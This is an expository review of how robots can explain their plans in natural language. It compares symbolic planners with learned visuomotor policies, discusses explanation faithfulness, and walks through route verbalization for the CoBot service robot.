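# Explaining robot plans in natural language: explicit planners and learned policies compared

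## Plans, utility functions, causal chains and learned policies

Explaining a robot's plan in natural language means describing what the robot will do, or has done, and why, in sentences a person can follow. The subject draws on robotics, automated planning (the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions) and research into how people explain things to one another. Interest in it is fairly recent. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, counted fewer than 20 publications on robots and explanation in 2000 and more than 100 a year by the early 2020s.

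Some robots choose their actions with a planner. Engineers write down a goal, what each action does and how to score an outcome, and a program works out what to do. Other robots use a neural network that has learned from recorded examples to turn camera images into motor commands. The planner's data contain its reasons as separate, named items, so putting them into words looks like translation. The network has no such items, so an explanation of its behaviour needs another source. The main dispute is how far this difference holds up when researchers test real explanations.

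### An errand as a planning problem

A planner works on a model of the world in which a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built STRIPS, a planner based on this scheme, in 1971, and most planning languages in use today descend from it. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) defines a planning task by the possible facts, the available actions, the facts true at the start, and the goal, which is a set of facts that should be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state in which the goal holds.

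In this example, an office robot must fetch a letter from the mail room and deliver it to an office. It starts at a charging dock beside the mail room, and two corridors, A and B, lead from the mail room to the office. Researchers have long studied errands like this. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses an office robot whose "pickup mail" action works only if the robot is in the mailroom and there is mail to take. A real courier robot, RHINO, planned letter deliveries between numbered rooms. *Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (2011) describes a case in which a slightly less efficient plan avoided the risk that RHINO would be unable to load a second letter.

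For the letter errand, five actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the mail room | Robot at the dock | Robot in the mail room; no longer at the dock |
| Pick up the letter | Robot in the mail room; letter in the mail room | Robot holds the letter; letter no longer lies in the mail room |
| Take corridor A | Robot in the mail room | Robot in the office; no longer in the mail room |
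| Take corridor B | Robot in the mail room | Robot in the office; no longer in the mail room |
| Hand over the letter | Robot in the office; robot holds the letter | Recipient has the letter; robot no longer holds it |

The goal is the single fact that the recipient has the letter. The table deliberately favours no action over another, because the planner chooses between them. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) cites Drew McDermott's maxim that such models should contain "axioms, not advice".

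The simplest way to choose is to search forward. At the dock, the robot can only enter the mail room. There it can pick up the letter or take either of two corridors to the office. If it takes a corridor without the letter, it reaches the office with an empty gripper. The model leaves out the way back, so no further action applies and the search abandons that branch. If the robot picks up the letter first, either corridor brings it to the office with the letter, and handing the letter over reaches the goal. The search visits six states and finds two plans of four actions each, which differ only in the corridor.

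Plain forward search is too slow for larger, real problems. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), it tries actions that are irrelevant to the goal, and the number of states can grow exponentially. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a given state is from the goal, and explore states with low estimates first. Most planners now work this way, according to *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025). In the letter errand, a heuristic could count the remaining actions, giving four at the dock, one in the office with the letter in hand, and infinity in the office without it.

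The finished plan has a structure that the list of steps does not show. Borrajo and Veloso define a causal link as a producer, a fact and a consumer: one action brings about a fact that a later action needs as a precondition. Picking up the letter produces the fact that the robot holds it, and handing it over consumes that fact. The link holds only if nothing undoes the fact in between. Putting the letter down halfway along the corridor would be what planning researchers call a threat to the link. Links join into causal chains. Entering the mail room makes the pick-up possible, which makes the handover possible, which achieves the goal. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013) treats links as a record of the role each step plays in achieving the goal, which is very close to what a person wants to know when asking "why are you doing that?".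 A program can recover the links from a finished plan by working backwards from the goal, even if the search that found the plan never used them.

Causal links can also guide a robot's behaviour, and Borrajo and Veloso use them to repair plans while the robot is moving. Suppose a colleague puts the letter into the robot's gripper at the dock. Later steps no longer need the pick-up, so the repair procedure deletes it. The procedure keeps the step of entering the mail room, because the corridors start there. An explanation built on those links would use the same record that the procedure uses to choose which steps to keep.

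### Scoring the plans

Both plans deliver the letter, so the goal alone cannot settle which one the robot should carry out. That takes a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes so that a planner can rank plans. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides, gave a robot this choice: corridor A takes 2 minutes with a collision probability of 0.05, and corridor B takes 1 minute with a probability of 0.20. One way to score them is

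cost = minutes + 10 × collision probability

where lower is better. Garlan attaches no weight to either quantity in this example, so the 10 is an assumed value. It amounts to saying that the robot's owner would accept one extra minute of driving to cut the chance of a collision by 0.1. With that weight corridor A wins. Reversing the sign turns the cost function into a utility function, and the ranking stays the same. The remaining actions add equally to both plans, so they drop out of the comparison.

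Larger problems use the same form with more terms. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, write the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* as C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ QAᵢ(s, a), where each QAᵢ is a named quantity such as travel time or expected collisions, and each kᵢ is a positive weight. Travel time is measured in minutes and collisions can be counted, but the modeller has to invent a scale for their robot's intrusiveness, with penalties for driving through semi-private and private areas. The weights, unlike the quantities, express what somebody cares about, so a stopwatch can show that the 2 minutes is wrong, but no measurement of the building can show that the 10 is wrong. Garlan's slides include another function, from a part by Rebekka Wohlrab, with weights of 0.8 on travel time and 0.1 each on safety and intrusiveness. An owner who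 put the 0.8 on safety might well get a different route.

Collisions happen by chance, so a robot following a fixed sequence of actions may end up in a situation the sequence does not cover. Planners for uncertain settings therefore often compute a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. People now associate the word "policy" with machine learning, but the planner that Sukkerd and colleagues built computes its policy from stated probabilities and a stated cost function, and both remain available afterwards. For explanation, having something like the table and the cost formula matters more than whether the robot runs a plan or a policy.

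### The same errand with a learned policy

An end-to-end learned policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor input directly into motor commands, has neither. In an early example, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) trained networks with 92,000 parameters to map raw camera images to a robot's motor torques (*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*).

Tang, Dai and Zhi (2026), in *MAVP*, collected 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, including packing a drawer and delivering the parts of an object, with a person steering the robot by remote control. The network receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, plus the positions of the joints, and outputs movements for the wheeled base, arms and grippers. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match what the demonstrator did in the same situation. To train such a robot for the letter errand, someone would steer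 it from dock to office a few dozen times. The network would then take in the current images, output the next short stretch of movement, and repeat this until the robot had handed over the letter.

The robot then stores a set of weights, numbers that training has fixed. (These are unrelated to the weights in a utility function.) While the robot runs, the network also computes activations, numbers that depend on the current input. Neither the weights nor the activations include an entry for "robot holds the letter", a collision probability for corridor A, or a penalty in minutes for a collision. Training did use a score, but it measured how far the robot's movements were from the demonstrator's. If every demonstrator took corridor A because B is crowded, the robot will probably take A too, and the network may contain no trace of the crowding. Policies trained by trial and error on a reward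 offer little more to base an explanation on. Sakai and Nagai (2021) point out in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that such an agent can only explain that its action should maximize the total reward.

Actual systems often don't fit the definition exactly. Tang and colleagues found that a policy that output base velocities without a map succeeded in 38% of runs on one task and 44% on another. With a map, explicit target positions for the base and some added training noise, success rose to 90% and 88%. A person can read a target position and see where the robot is about to go, but not why. Other designs have layers that look like planning from outside. In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's own account from January 2026, a humanoid unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions. A slow network that handles language and scenes sets goals for a faster one that moves the joints.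 But the goals are passed as "latents", strings of numbers that get their meaning from training and come with no dictionary.

Researchers can find something in a learned policy's activations that drives its behaviour, so Marfil and colleagues go too far in concluding that the reasons behind black-box behaviour are not accessible. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that take an instruction as well as images, and could recover the instruction from the activations with a simple statistical probe. They also recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy while it faced another scene with another instruction. One model, π0.5, then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although two others did so only a little over half the time. When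 the researchers repeated this on a physical arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the gripper still went to the old spot in all 50 runs, and closed on the wrong block or on air. In this case, the activations held something closer to "reach to this position" than to "pick up the block", so a sentence about picking up the block would have misdescribed it.

### What a listener may ask

The information a robot needs to explain its plan depends on the question. If a listener asks what the robot will do, it can list the steps: enter the mail room, pick up the letter, take corridor A and hand the letter over. If asked why it enters the mail room, a planning robot can cite a causal link, since it can pick up the letter only there. If asked why it takes corridor A rather than B, it has to use the utility function, because the two plans' causal links differ only in the corridor's name. An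 answer to a "why this rather than that?" question is called a contrastive explanation.

The wording of a question does not always show which of these the listener means. Fox and colleagues note that "Why did you do that?" may be a request for the later step that the action supports, but in a short plan it more likely means "I would have done something else". Sakai and Nagai, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, divide "why" differently, into "how come?" and "what for?". In their example, a user asks for a cold drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers "how come?", and the user's wish for a cold drink later on answers "what for?". In planning terms, the first answer cites a fact in the starting state, and the second cites something later in the causal chain.

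These questions don't cover everything people want to know. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 participants. The largest category, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of how the robot carried out the task. Why-questions, which researchers favour most, had the second-lowest average importance. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly. A planner can answer some hypothetical questions by planning again from a changed state, such as one where corridor A is blocked.

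Any of these answers can sound right but misrepresent how the robot made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. Suppose the planning robot and the learned one both take corridor A, and both explain that a collision is less likely there. We can check the planner's explanation by raising A's collision probability to 0.20. The planner then switches to B, which is quicker, so A's lower risk did determine its original choice. The learned robot might take corridor A however many boxes stood in it, because its demonstrators always went that way, in which case its explanation would be just as plausible but false.

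The learned robot's sentence is also a post-hoc explanation, produced after the fact by a method that had no part in choosing the action. Such explanations can be accurate, but producing them this way doesn't ensure it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written will produce what people find convincing, with no guarantee of faithfulness. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise warn that a language model without access to the robot's records may make up its answers.

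Asking users does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would work better with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, which applies to planners too. For neural networks, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

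An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports how the robot made its decision, even if the robot was wrong about the world. If the planning robot chose its route using an estimated 0.05 chance of a collision in corridor A, an explanation that cites that estimate is faithful even if the true chance is 0.3.

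## Why explicit goals and causes should be easier to put into words

If a faithful explanation reports how a robot made its decision, it should be easier to produce when the robot decides by using written goals and causes. Fox and colleagues argued this in 2017, contrasting planners with deep neural networks such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose individual moves nobody could fully explain. Garlan's group at Carnegie Mellon University builds on the same idea and adds an explicit utility function to the explicit goal. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) proposes that a robot that decides for human-like reasons can readily explain itself in natural language.

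The argument has five premises. A planner's model has named parts that correspond to words. The model either records the reason for a step or lets a program compute it. The explanation describes the same structure that selected the action. People can answer "what if" questions by changing one thing and running the planner again. The plan exists before the robot moves, so people can read it in advance. An end-to-end policy lacks these properties or has them in a weaker form, but even for planners, some of the premises are less certain than others.

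### Names and what they refer to

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, keep the robot's objectives especially close to ordinary language. They write them in temporal logic, a formal notation for what happens over time, in which G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". Their example is a shopping robot with two rules:

∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)

∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

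Under the upper rule, the robot should end up outside the store with as many objects as possible. Under the lower rule, it must never be outside with an object it hasn't bought. A program needs little more than a dictionary and some grammar to turn either rule into English. Arnold and colleagues consider reward functions much harder to read, and the letter errand supports their view. Its goal is easy to state: the recipient has the letter. But somebody has to explain what tradeoff the 10 in the cost formula represents.

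Korpan and Epstein also concede that most people find planners' representations opaque. They therefore build the robot's controller from small procedures, called Advisors, that support or veto actions for reasons people recognise, such as "get closer to the goal" or "do not move into that wall". An explanation can then repeat those reasons. They had run their system in simulation but had not yet tested its effect on listeners.

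Part of a program can do less than its name suggests. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and so assumed what they needed to prove. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he advised them to call the part "G0034" and see if they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

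The letter errand fails this test. If we rename "robot holds the letter" as G0034 throughout, the planner produces exactly the same plan, so the English name has no effect on its planning. Other software connects the symbol to the letter, perhaps by setting G0034 to true whenever a sensor in the gripper registers contact. If the gripper has closed on the edge of a shelf, the robot will wrongly report that it has the letter.

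We can at least check a symbol like this by watching the gripper and counting how often the symbol is right. Words like "helping" are more troublesome. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a robot should say it is helping if nothing in its architecture represents help, and they call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to appeal to a norm that played no part in its choice. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* applies McDermott's complaint to learned systems too, citing a DeepMind founder's remark about AlphaGo's "goal". The complaint applies more strongly to end-to-end policies than to planners, because researchers have to find something like G0034 in a policy's activations before they can test what it stands for.

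### Finding the reason in a large model

Some reasons are hard to guess from behaviour. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, with no apparent need. It does this to meet peak demand in the evening, when the load is too heavy to reconfigure the network. The planner's model connects the afternoon action to the evening requirement, so a program can recover the reason. A network trained on operators' past decisions might reverse the current at the same hour without storing any connection to the evening.

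But even when a model contains a reason, a person may find it hard to follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. He argues that rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these categories and ties simulatability to the reader's cognitive load.

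Lipton was writing about models that make predictions, but planning models also grow quickly. The letter errand had six reachable states. With ten letters, each in the mail room, on the robot or delivered, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, not counting the robot's position.

Fox and colleagues concede that linear programming, though well understood, gives results that are hard to explain without appealing to authority. Explaining why no plan exists is harder still, because the evidence may be an exhaustive search that nobody can condense into a short argument. The best reply is that people seldom ask about the whole model. Someone who asks why the robot entered the mail room needs only one causal link, however many letters there are. So a large planning model can remain decomposable even though it is no longer simulatable.

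Even then, the parts can mislead when they depend on one another. In Lipton's example, a linear model that predicts flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age. A robot's weight on collisions might similarly change meaning once the modeller adds a penalty for driving through crowds.

### Whether the explanation describes what chose the action

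Arnold and colleagues use a standard example from philosophy to distinguish prediction from explanation. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. An observer may likewise predict a robot's behaviour from patterns without finding what produces it. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If a robot drops an object, an explicit plan can show whether letting go was one of the steps, and the robot's records can show whether it misheard an instruction. If neither happened, the gripper probably slipped. Without a plan, these causes are hard to tell apart.

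Most planners choose by a fixed, repeatable rule, so a programmer can trace each choice. But the trace may only show that a heuristic gave one state a lower number than another, and Fox and colleagues do not accept "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer. Most explanations therefore refer to the model (the goal, the preconditions and the costs) and leave out the search. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues acknowledge in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) that their explanations, which work with any planner, cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

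This omission is harmless if the planner always finds the lowest-cost plan. Corridor A costs 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5 and corridor B costs 1 + 10 × 0.20 = 3, so the planner takes A whatever order it searches in. But with a weight of about 6.7 instead of 10, the corridors would cost the same, and the planner might take A only because A came first in the file. An explanation drawn from the model would miss that, and it could also miss the real reason if the planner stops at the first plan that works. The premise is therefore safest for planners that optimise, especially when one plan is clearly better than the rest.

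An end-to-end policy's choices also have causes, in its weights and activations. But people don't ask for reasons in those terms, so someone has to find a sentence that describes the causes in ordinary language and then show that it is accurate.

### Solving again, and reading ahead

To answer "why didn't you do B?", Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the point in question, inserting B and planning again from there. Suppose someone asks why the robot didn't take the corridor before picking up the letter. With that move inserted, the planner finds no way to reach the goal, which answers the question. In other problems, the planner may undo B and go back to its original plan, so Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding it to return to the state where B was inserted. If it still rejoins the original plan later, the explanation can compare the two routes by the measure the planner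 is trying to minimize.

Krarup and colleagues turn a user's question about a plan into a constraint, add it to the model and run the same planner on the constrained model. They collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans in three settings, and 151 asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The study concerned users who know the planner's model well, which may be why its results differ from Wachowiak and colleagues' findings for household robots.

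Krarup and colleagues' method requires the user and the planner to share names for actions and objects. If the user asks why the robot didn't take the lift and the model contains no lift, the question can't be turned into a constraint. The approach is still in use. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web tool that repeatedly changes the model and plans again, for problems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities.

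Researchers can also rerun a learned policy with a changed input, such as an image with boxes in corridor A, and the resulting behavior is good evidence about the policy. But they can't raise the penalty for a collision, because no number in the network represents that penalty. An edited image may also be unlike anything in the training data.

Because a plan exists in advance, people can object to it before the robot moves, and software can monitor the facts it relies on. Fox and colleagues describe ROSPlan, a planning system for robots that builds a filter from the preconditions of the actions in a plan. If a connection between two locations disappears from its knowledge base, the filter triggers a notification, and the robot can report why it needs a new plan. When a planner computes a policy instead, people can't know exactly which actions the robot will take, because that depends on chance,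 but the planner can still give the expected time and number of collisions beforehand. An end-to-end policy that outputs only the next short stretch of movement gives people very little to review in advance.

### Whether people explain machines by their purposes

This helps only if listeners want to hear about goals and causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports that people explain human actions by citing beliefs, desires and intentions, and leave out beliefs that are already clear to the listener.

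People also attribute goals to machines. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to describe and explain a car's behaviour in animated traffic scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. Telling half of the writers that the car drove itself made no significant difference to the ratings. Even when asked only to describe the car's actions, writers mentioned its goals or intentions in 138 of 361 answers. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, the better and more trustworthy raters found it, and no other feature predicted their ratings as well.

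Explanations of what had influenced the car scored about as well as those written in answer to a question about its goal, so the preference for purposes was not exclusive. Both scored slightly better than descriptions of how a changed scene would have led the car to act differently. This is not evidence against answering questions by planning again, because the question about the goal was itself contrastive. It asked why the car took these actions "over different actions".

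In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) asked 180 people what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each saw a picture of one of three robots, from a one-armed machine to a lifelike android. Most of the 1,800 answers referred to what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and such answers were more common for the human-like robots. Some of these answers are close to what a planner stores. "The fridge was empty", which they classed as perception, could be a fact in the starting state. "To keep the plant healthy", which they classed as desire, could be a goal.

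Stating the goal is often not enough. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) showed 33 people surprising behaviour by a kitchen robot, such as going to the dishwasher first when its task was to clear cups from the table. On average, participants rated explanations that gave only the high-level goal 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness, and those that gave the key circumstances behind the action 4.38. They had already read what the task was, so they learned nothing new from the goal, whereas Gyevnar and colleagues had not told their raters where the car was going. Listeners seem to value whichever of the goal and the circumstances they don't already know, and a planner's model contains both.

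Gyevnar and colleagues think their results support building systems around explicit goals, because people would find the explanations more intuitive. But people in their study attributed purposes to cars even though the cars were only animations, so listeners might be just as pleased with an explanation that invents a purpose for a learned policy.

### Clear explanations of the wrong goal

A robot can accurately explain a bad plan. Suppose the shopping robot's designers forget the rule against shoplifting, and it leaves with a watch and a pair of glasses when it has enough money for only one of them. If someone asks why, it can truthfully answer that its goal was to leave with as many objects as possible. Arnold and colleagues also report a real case from Pittsburgh, in which a delivery robot waiting for a crossing light blocked the dropped kerb that a student in a wheelchair needed to get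 off the street. If the robot had said it was waiting for the light, its explanation would have been true and clear.

Lipton suggests that people ask for explanations because formal objectives leave out things they care about. For instance, a hiring algorithm should be ethical and legal as well as productive, but ethics is hard to express as a number. If he is right, an explanation that only restates the utility function will leave out the same things.

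The defence of explicit models is that people can find and correct such errors. A reader of the shopping robot's single rule might well notice that it doesn't mention paying, and adding the missing rule takes one line. But people don't reliably notice such problems without help. Garlan's group gave participants a set of priorities and asked whether a robot's plan was the best one for those priorities. Without an explanation of the trade-offs, participants tended to agree with the robot, even when its priorities conflicted with the ones they had been given. Correcting an end-to-end policy takes more work, because its objective is spread across its demonstrations and someone may have to record new ones.

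### What explicit models leave out

Planners may also look easy to explain because their engineers have left the hard parts out of the model. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that perception and movement, which people find effortless, are especially hard for machines. It adds that most symbolic AI research dealt with reasoning about input that had already been perceived. In the letter errand, "pick up the letter" is a single action, and the table doesn't describe how fingers close around an envelope.

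*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) finds a similar limit within planning. It reports that earlier explanation methods, which rely on discrete, labelled states and actions, do not transfer to a planner that computes a rover's path under continuous, uncertain motion. Continuous quantities are not always an obstacle, since the tool for hybrid systems handles them, but that tool still needs named actions.

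Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks. One compromise is to let a planner choose among learned skills. The robot could then explain why it picked up the letter, but not why its gripper approached from the left.

### Predictions

The argument makes several predictions that experiments can check:

- When experimenters change a factor that an explanation cites, such as corridor A's collision probability, a planner's behaviour should change accordingly more often than an end-to-end policy's.
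- People who have read a planner's explanation should be better at predicting what the robot will do in a new situation than people who have read an explanation of an equally capable end-to-end policy.
- The planner's advantage should be greatest for questions about one step or one alternative. It should shrink for questions about the whole plan, and for tasks whose difficulty lies in perception or fine movement.
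- Learned policies that write out reasons before they act should catch up with planners only to the extent that those reasons control their actions.

An end-to-end policy whose explanations passed these tests as often as a planner's, on the same tasks, would refute the argument.

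## Turning the steps of a plan into sentences

Someone who asks only what a robot will do, or what it did, wants the steps and not the reasons for them. A planner already outputs these as a list of named steps, but people have had to write much of the wording by hand. Even a fluent sentence can misdescribe the plan or the robot's movements.

### Instructions from a planner's output

*Natural Language Generation from Plans* (Mellish and Evans, 1989) describes a program that turns plans from NONLIN, a 1976 planner, into instructions for a person. The program selects what to mention and in what order, simplifies this content with rewrite rules, builds a grammatical structure for each sentence, and puts the words in sequence. Someone has to write a lexicon for each new subject, with a verb for every action and a noun phrase for every object.

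The program produced good text for a recipe ("Melt the fat, fry the onion in it"), although Mellish and Evans had written the input by hand to resemble a plan. They call its text for a house-building plan repetitive and quite hard to follow, partly because of how the plan named its actions. The recipe represented frying as an action that applies to some food in some container, so the program could detect when an object came up again and call it "it". The house plan stored "install rough wiring" as a single symbol, which was enough to schedule the work, but the program couldn't identify the wiring as a separate object. Similarly, if the planner in the letter errand stores "pick up the letter" and "hand over the letter" as single symbols, the robot has to say "the letter" both times.

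Wording can also add claims that the plan doesn't make. NONLIN treats every action as instantaneous, and if a plan leaves two actions unordered, this means only that either may come first. The program joins such actions with "meanwhile", which reads better but implies that people should do them at the same time. Mellish and Evans acknowledge that hiding the planner's limitations in this way could be very dangerous if correct execution were critical.

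### A route through labelled buildings

Those instructions were for a reader who would carry them out. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) instead wanted a robot to describe its own trips. Their robot, CoBot, escorts visitors and carries objects around three Carnegie Mellon buildings connected by bridges. They call converting a robot's experience into language "verbalization", by analogy with visualization.

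CoBot's map consists of points and edges. A point (x, y, b, z) is a position on floor z of building b. An edge ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩ connects two points, where d is the distance between them and t is the time the robot takes to travel it. For narration, people add labels such as "Office-3201" or "Kitchen-71" to the points, and keep lists of the points that belong to each corridor or bridge. A route plan has a start, a finish, the turning points along the way and the straight edges that connect them.

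A program can narrate such a plan without any labels by alternating distances and turns: "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left", and so on to the destination. This is accurate, but it won't help an office worker who wants to know whether the robot came past her door, and it is too long for someone who wants only the total distance. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore provide three settings, which together make up what they call the verbalization space:

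- Abstraction sets the vocabulary, from raw coordinates at level 1 to landmarks at level 4.
- Specificity sets the amount of detail. A general picture covers the route as a whole, a summary has one part for each floor, and a detailed narrative describes every edge.
- Locality sets the part of the route to describe: all of it, one building or floor, or the surroundings of a single point such as the 8th-floor kitchen.

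Selvaraj (2017), in *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, lists what CoBot reports for each combination of abstraction and specificity when the listener asks about the whole route:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General picture | Coordinates of start and finish | Total distance and time | Total distance and time | First and last landmark |
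| Summary (for each floor) | Coordinates of start and finish | Distance and time | Distance and angles | First and last landmark |
| Detailed narrative | Coordinates of start and finish; time for each edge | Angle of each turn; distance and time for each edge | Left or right at each turn; distance for each edge | Every landmark on the way |

Four levels of abstraction, three of specificity and three of locality give 36 settings, though some produce the same text. The general picture contains the same items at levels 2 and 3. On a route that stays on one floor, the summary matches the general picture. Because each level has its own vocabulary, no setting produces "I went 20 metres down the 7400 corridor", which combines a distance with a landmark.

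### From Office 3201 to Office 7416

Rosenthal and colleagues work through a trip from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh. Suppose a researcher wants to hear everything, so the settings are level 4, the whole route and a detailed narrative. The program then goes through six steps:

1. It chooses the vocabulary. Level 4 calls for room numbers, room types, corridors and bridges.
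2. It annotates the route by looking up each point on the map and attaching the label.
3. It cuts the route down to the part the listener asked about, which here is all of it.
4. It divides the route into segments by merging neighbouring points that share a label. This leaves seven segments.
5. It fills in a handwritten template for each segment. The template for corridors and bridges is "I [went through/took] the [corridor/bridge]", and the program picks the verb at random to avoid repetition.
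6. It joins the sentences with "then".

| Label | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Office-3201 | I started from Office 3201 |
| Corridor-3200 | I went through the 3200 corridor |
| Elevator | I took the elevator to the seventh floor |
| Bridge-7 | I took the 7th floor bridge |
| Kitchen-71 | I passed the kitchen |
| Corridor-7400 | I went through the 7400 corridor |
| Office-7416 | I reached Office 7416 |

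Someone who walked with the robot may only want to know how far they went on the seventh floor. That corresponds to level 2, the seventh floor and a general picture. The program now attaches distances and times instead of landmarks, discards the third floor and treats what remains as one segment. The output is "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor." It omits the bridge, the kitchen and the corridor, although they are still in the plan.

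For the letter errand, the researcher's settings would give something like "I started from the dock, then I passed the mail room, then I took corridor A, then I reached the office." This description leaves out the letter because picking it up and handing it over don't change the robot's position, so neither action appears in a route.

### What the test measured

Rosenthal and colleagues generated 12 routes that stayed on one floor and 12 that crossed several. They produced all 36 versions of each route, for a total of 864 narrations. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, summaries 14 to 21, and general pictures 10 to 18. Among the short versions, those with landmarks were longer than those with distances and times. Narrations with a narrower locality were shorter.

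The counts show that the settings change the text as intended. They don't measure whether readers understood where the robot had been or found the narration the right length. They don't measure accuracy either, since naming the wrong corridor would not change the number of words. Rosenthal and colleagues considered the need for such narrations already well documented and tested only whether they could vary them.

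The program also worked from route plans in this test, not from completed trips. Rosenthal and colleagues do not yet distinguish between future and past tense. A narration in the future tense resembles satnav directions, while one in the past tense is meant to describe what the robot experienced. If somebody blocks the bridge and the robot goes another way, "I took the 7th floor bridge" matches the plan but not the trip. To describe a past trip accurately, the program needs the path that the robot recorded.

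The settings also do not cover every listener Rosenthal and colleagues have in mind. One is an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late. A detailed narrative at level 2 can show which stretch took longest, but no setting gives a cause. A later system, PlanVerb, adds reasons to this scheme.

### When a label is missing

Levels 1 to 3 need only the map's geometry, while level 4 depends on the labels. If the seventh-floor kitchen had no label, the program would have nothing to put in the template for that segment. The narration would probably go from the bridge straight to the 7400 corridor and omit the place where the robot turns left. Without a label for Office 7416, the last sentence would have an empty slot. The published algorithm does not substitute a distance or a turn when a label is missing. An outdated label is worse, because the narration still reads smoothly and only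 someone who knows the building would notice the mistake.

Selvaraj concedes that labelling maps by hand doesn't scale, and tried to have the robot produce one kind of label itself. When CoBot leaves a lift, it normally has to ask people nearby whether it has reached the right floor. Selvaraj trained a neural network to recognise the floor from a camera image of the scene outside the lift, using three training images for each of six floors. The network identified the floor correctly in all 30 test images.

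Selvaraj attributes the high accuracy partly to having taken the test images in much the same conditions as the training images, at a similar time of day. A floor number is also one of the easier labels to obtain, since there are only six possible answers and the robot always stops at the same spot. A level 4 narration also needs names for offices, kitchens and corridors.

### Finding the settings in a question

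Few visitors will name settings such as "general picture" or "level 2" when they ask for a narration. In *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization* (2016), Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues studied how people ask for different narrations in conversation. They used the results to train a language model to convert a user's words into settings. The model is of a kind that predates today's chatbots. If someone says "briefly, what did you do on the seventh floor?", it should select that floor and a general picture. If the person then asks for more detail, it should raise the specificity and leave the other settings unchanged.

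Perera and colleagues' approach requires somebody to collect example requests and match them to settings. Better settings also don't make up for a poor map. If a user asks what happened near the printer but nobody has labelled it on the map, the robot may work out that the question is about a landmark but still can't find the relevant part of the route.

Perera and Veloso (2018), in *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, let users fill some of these gaps. Their CoBots use log files to answer questions about time and distance. The logs record where each robot went and what task it was doing. To find the farthest it travelled while delivering a book, the robot selects its book deliveries and takes the maximum distance. It also stores the meanings of people's phrases, such as room F8002 for "Manuela's office". When it can't match a phrase, it asks the user and stores the answer.

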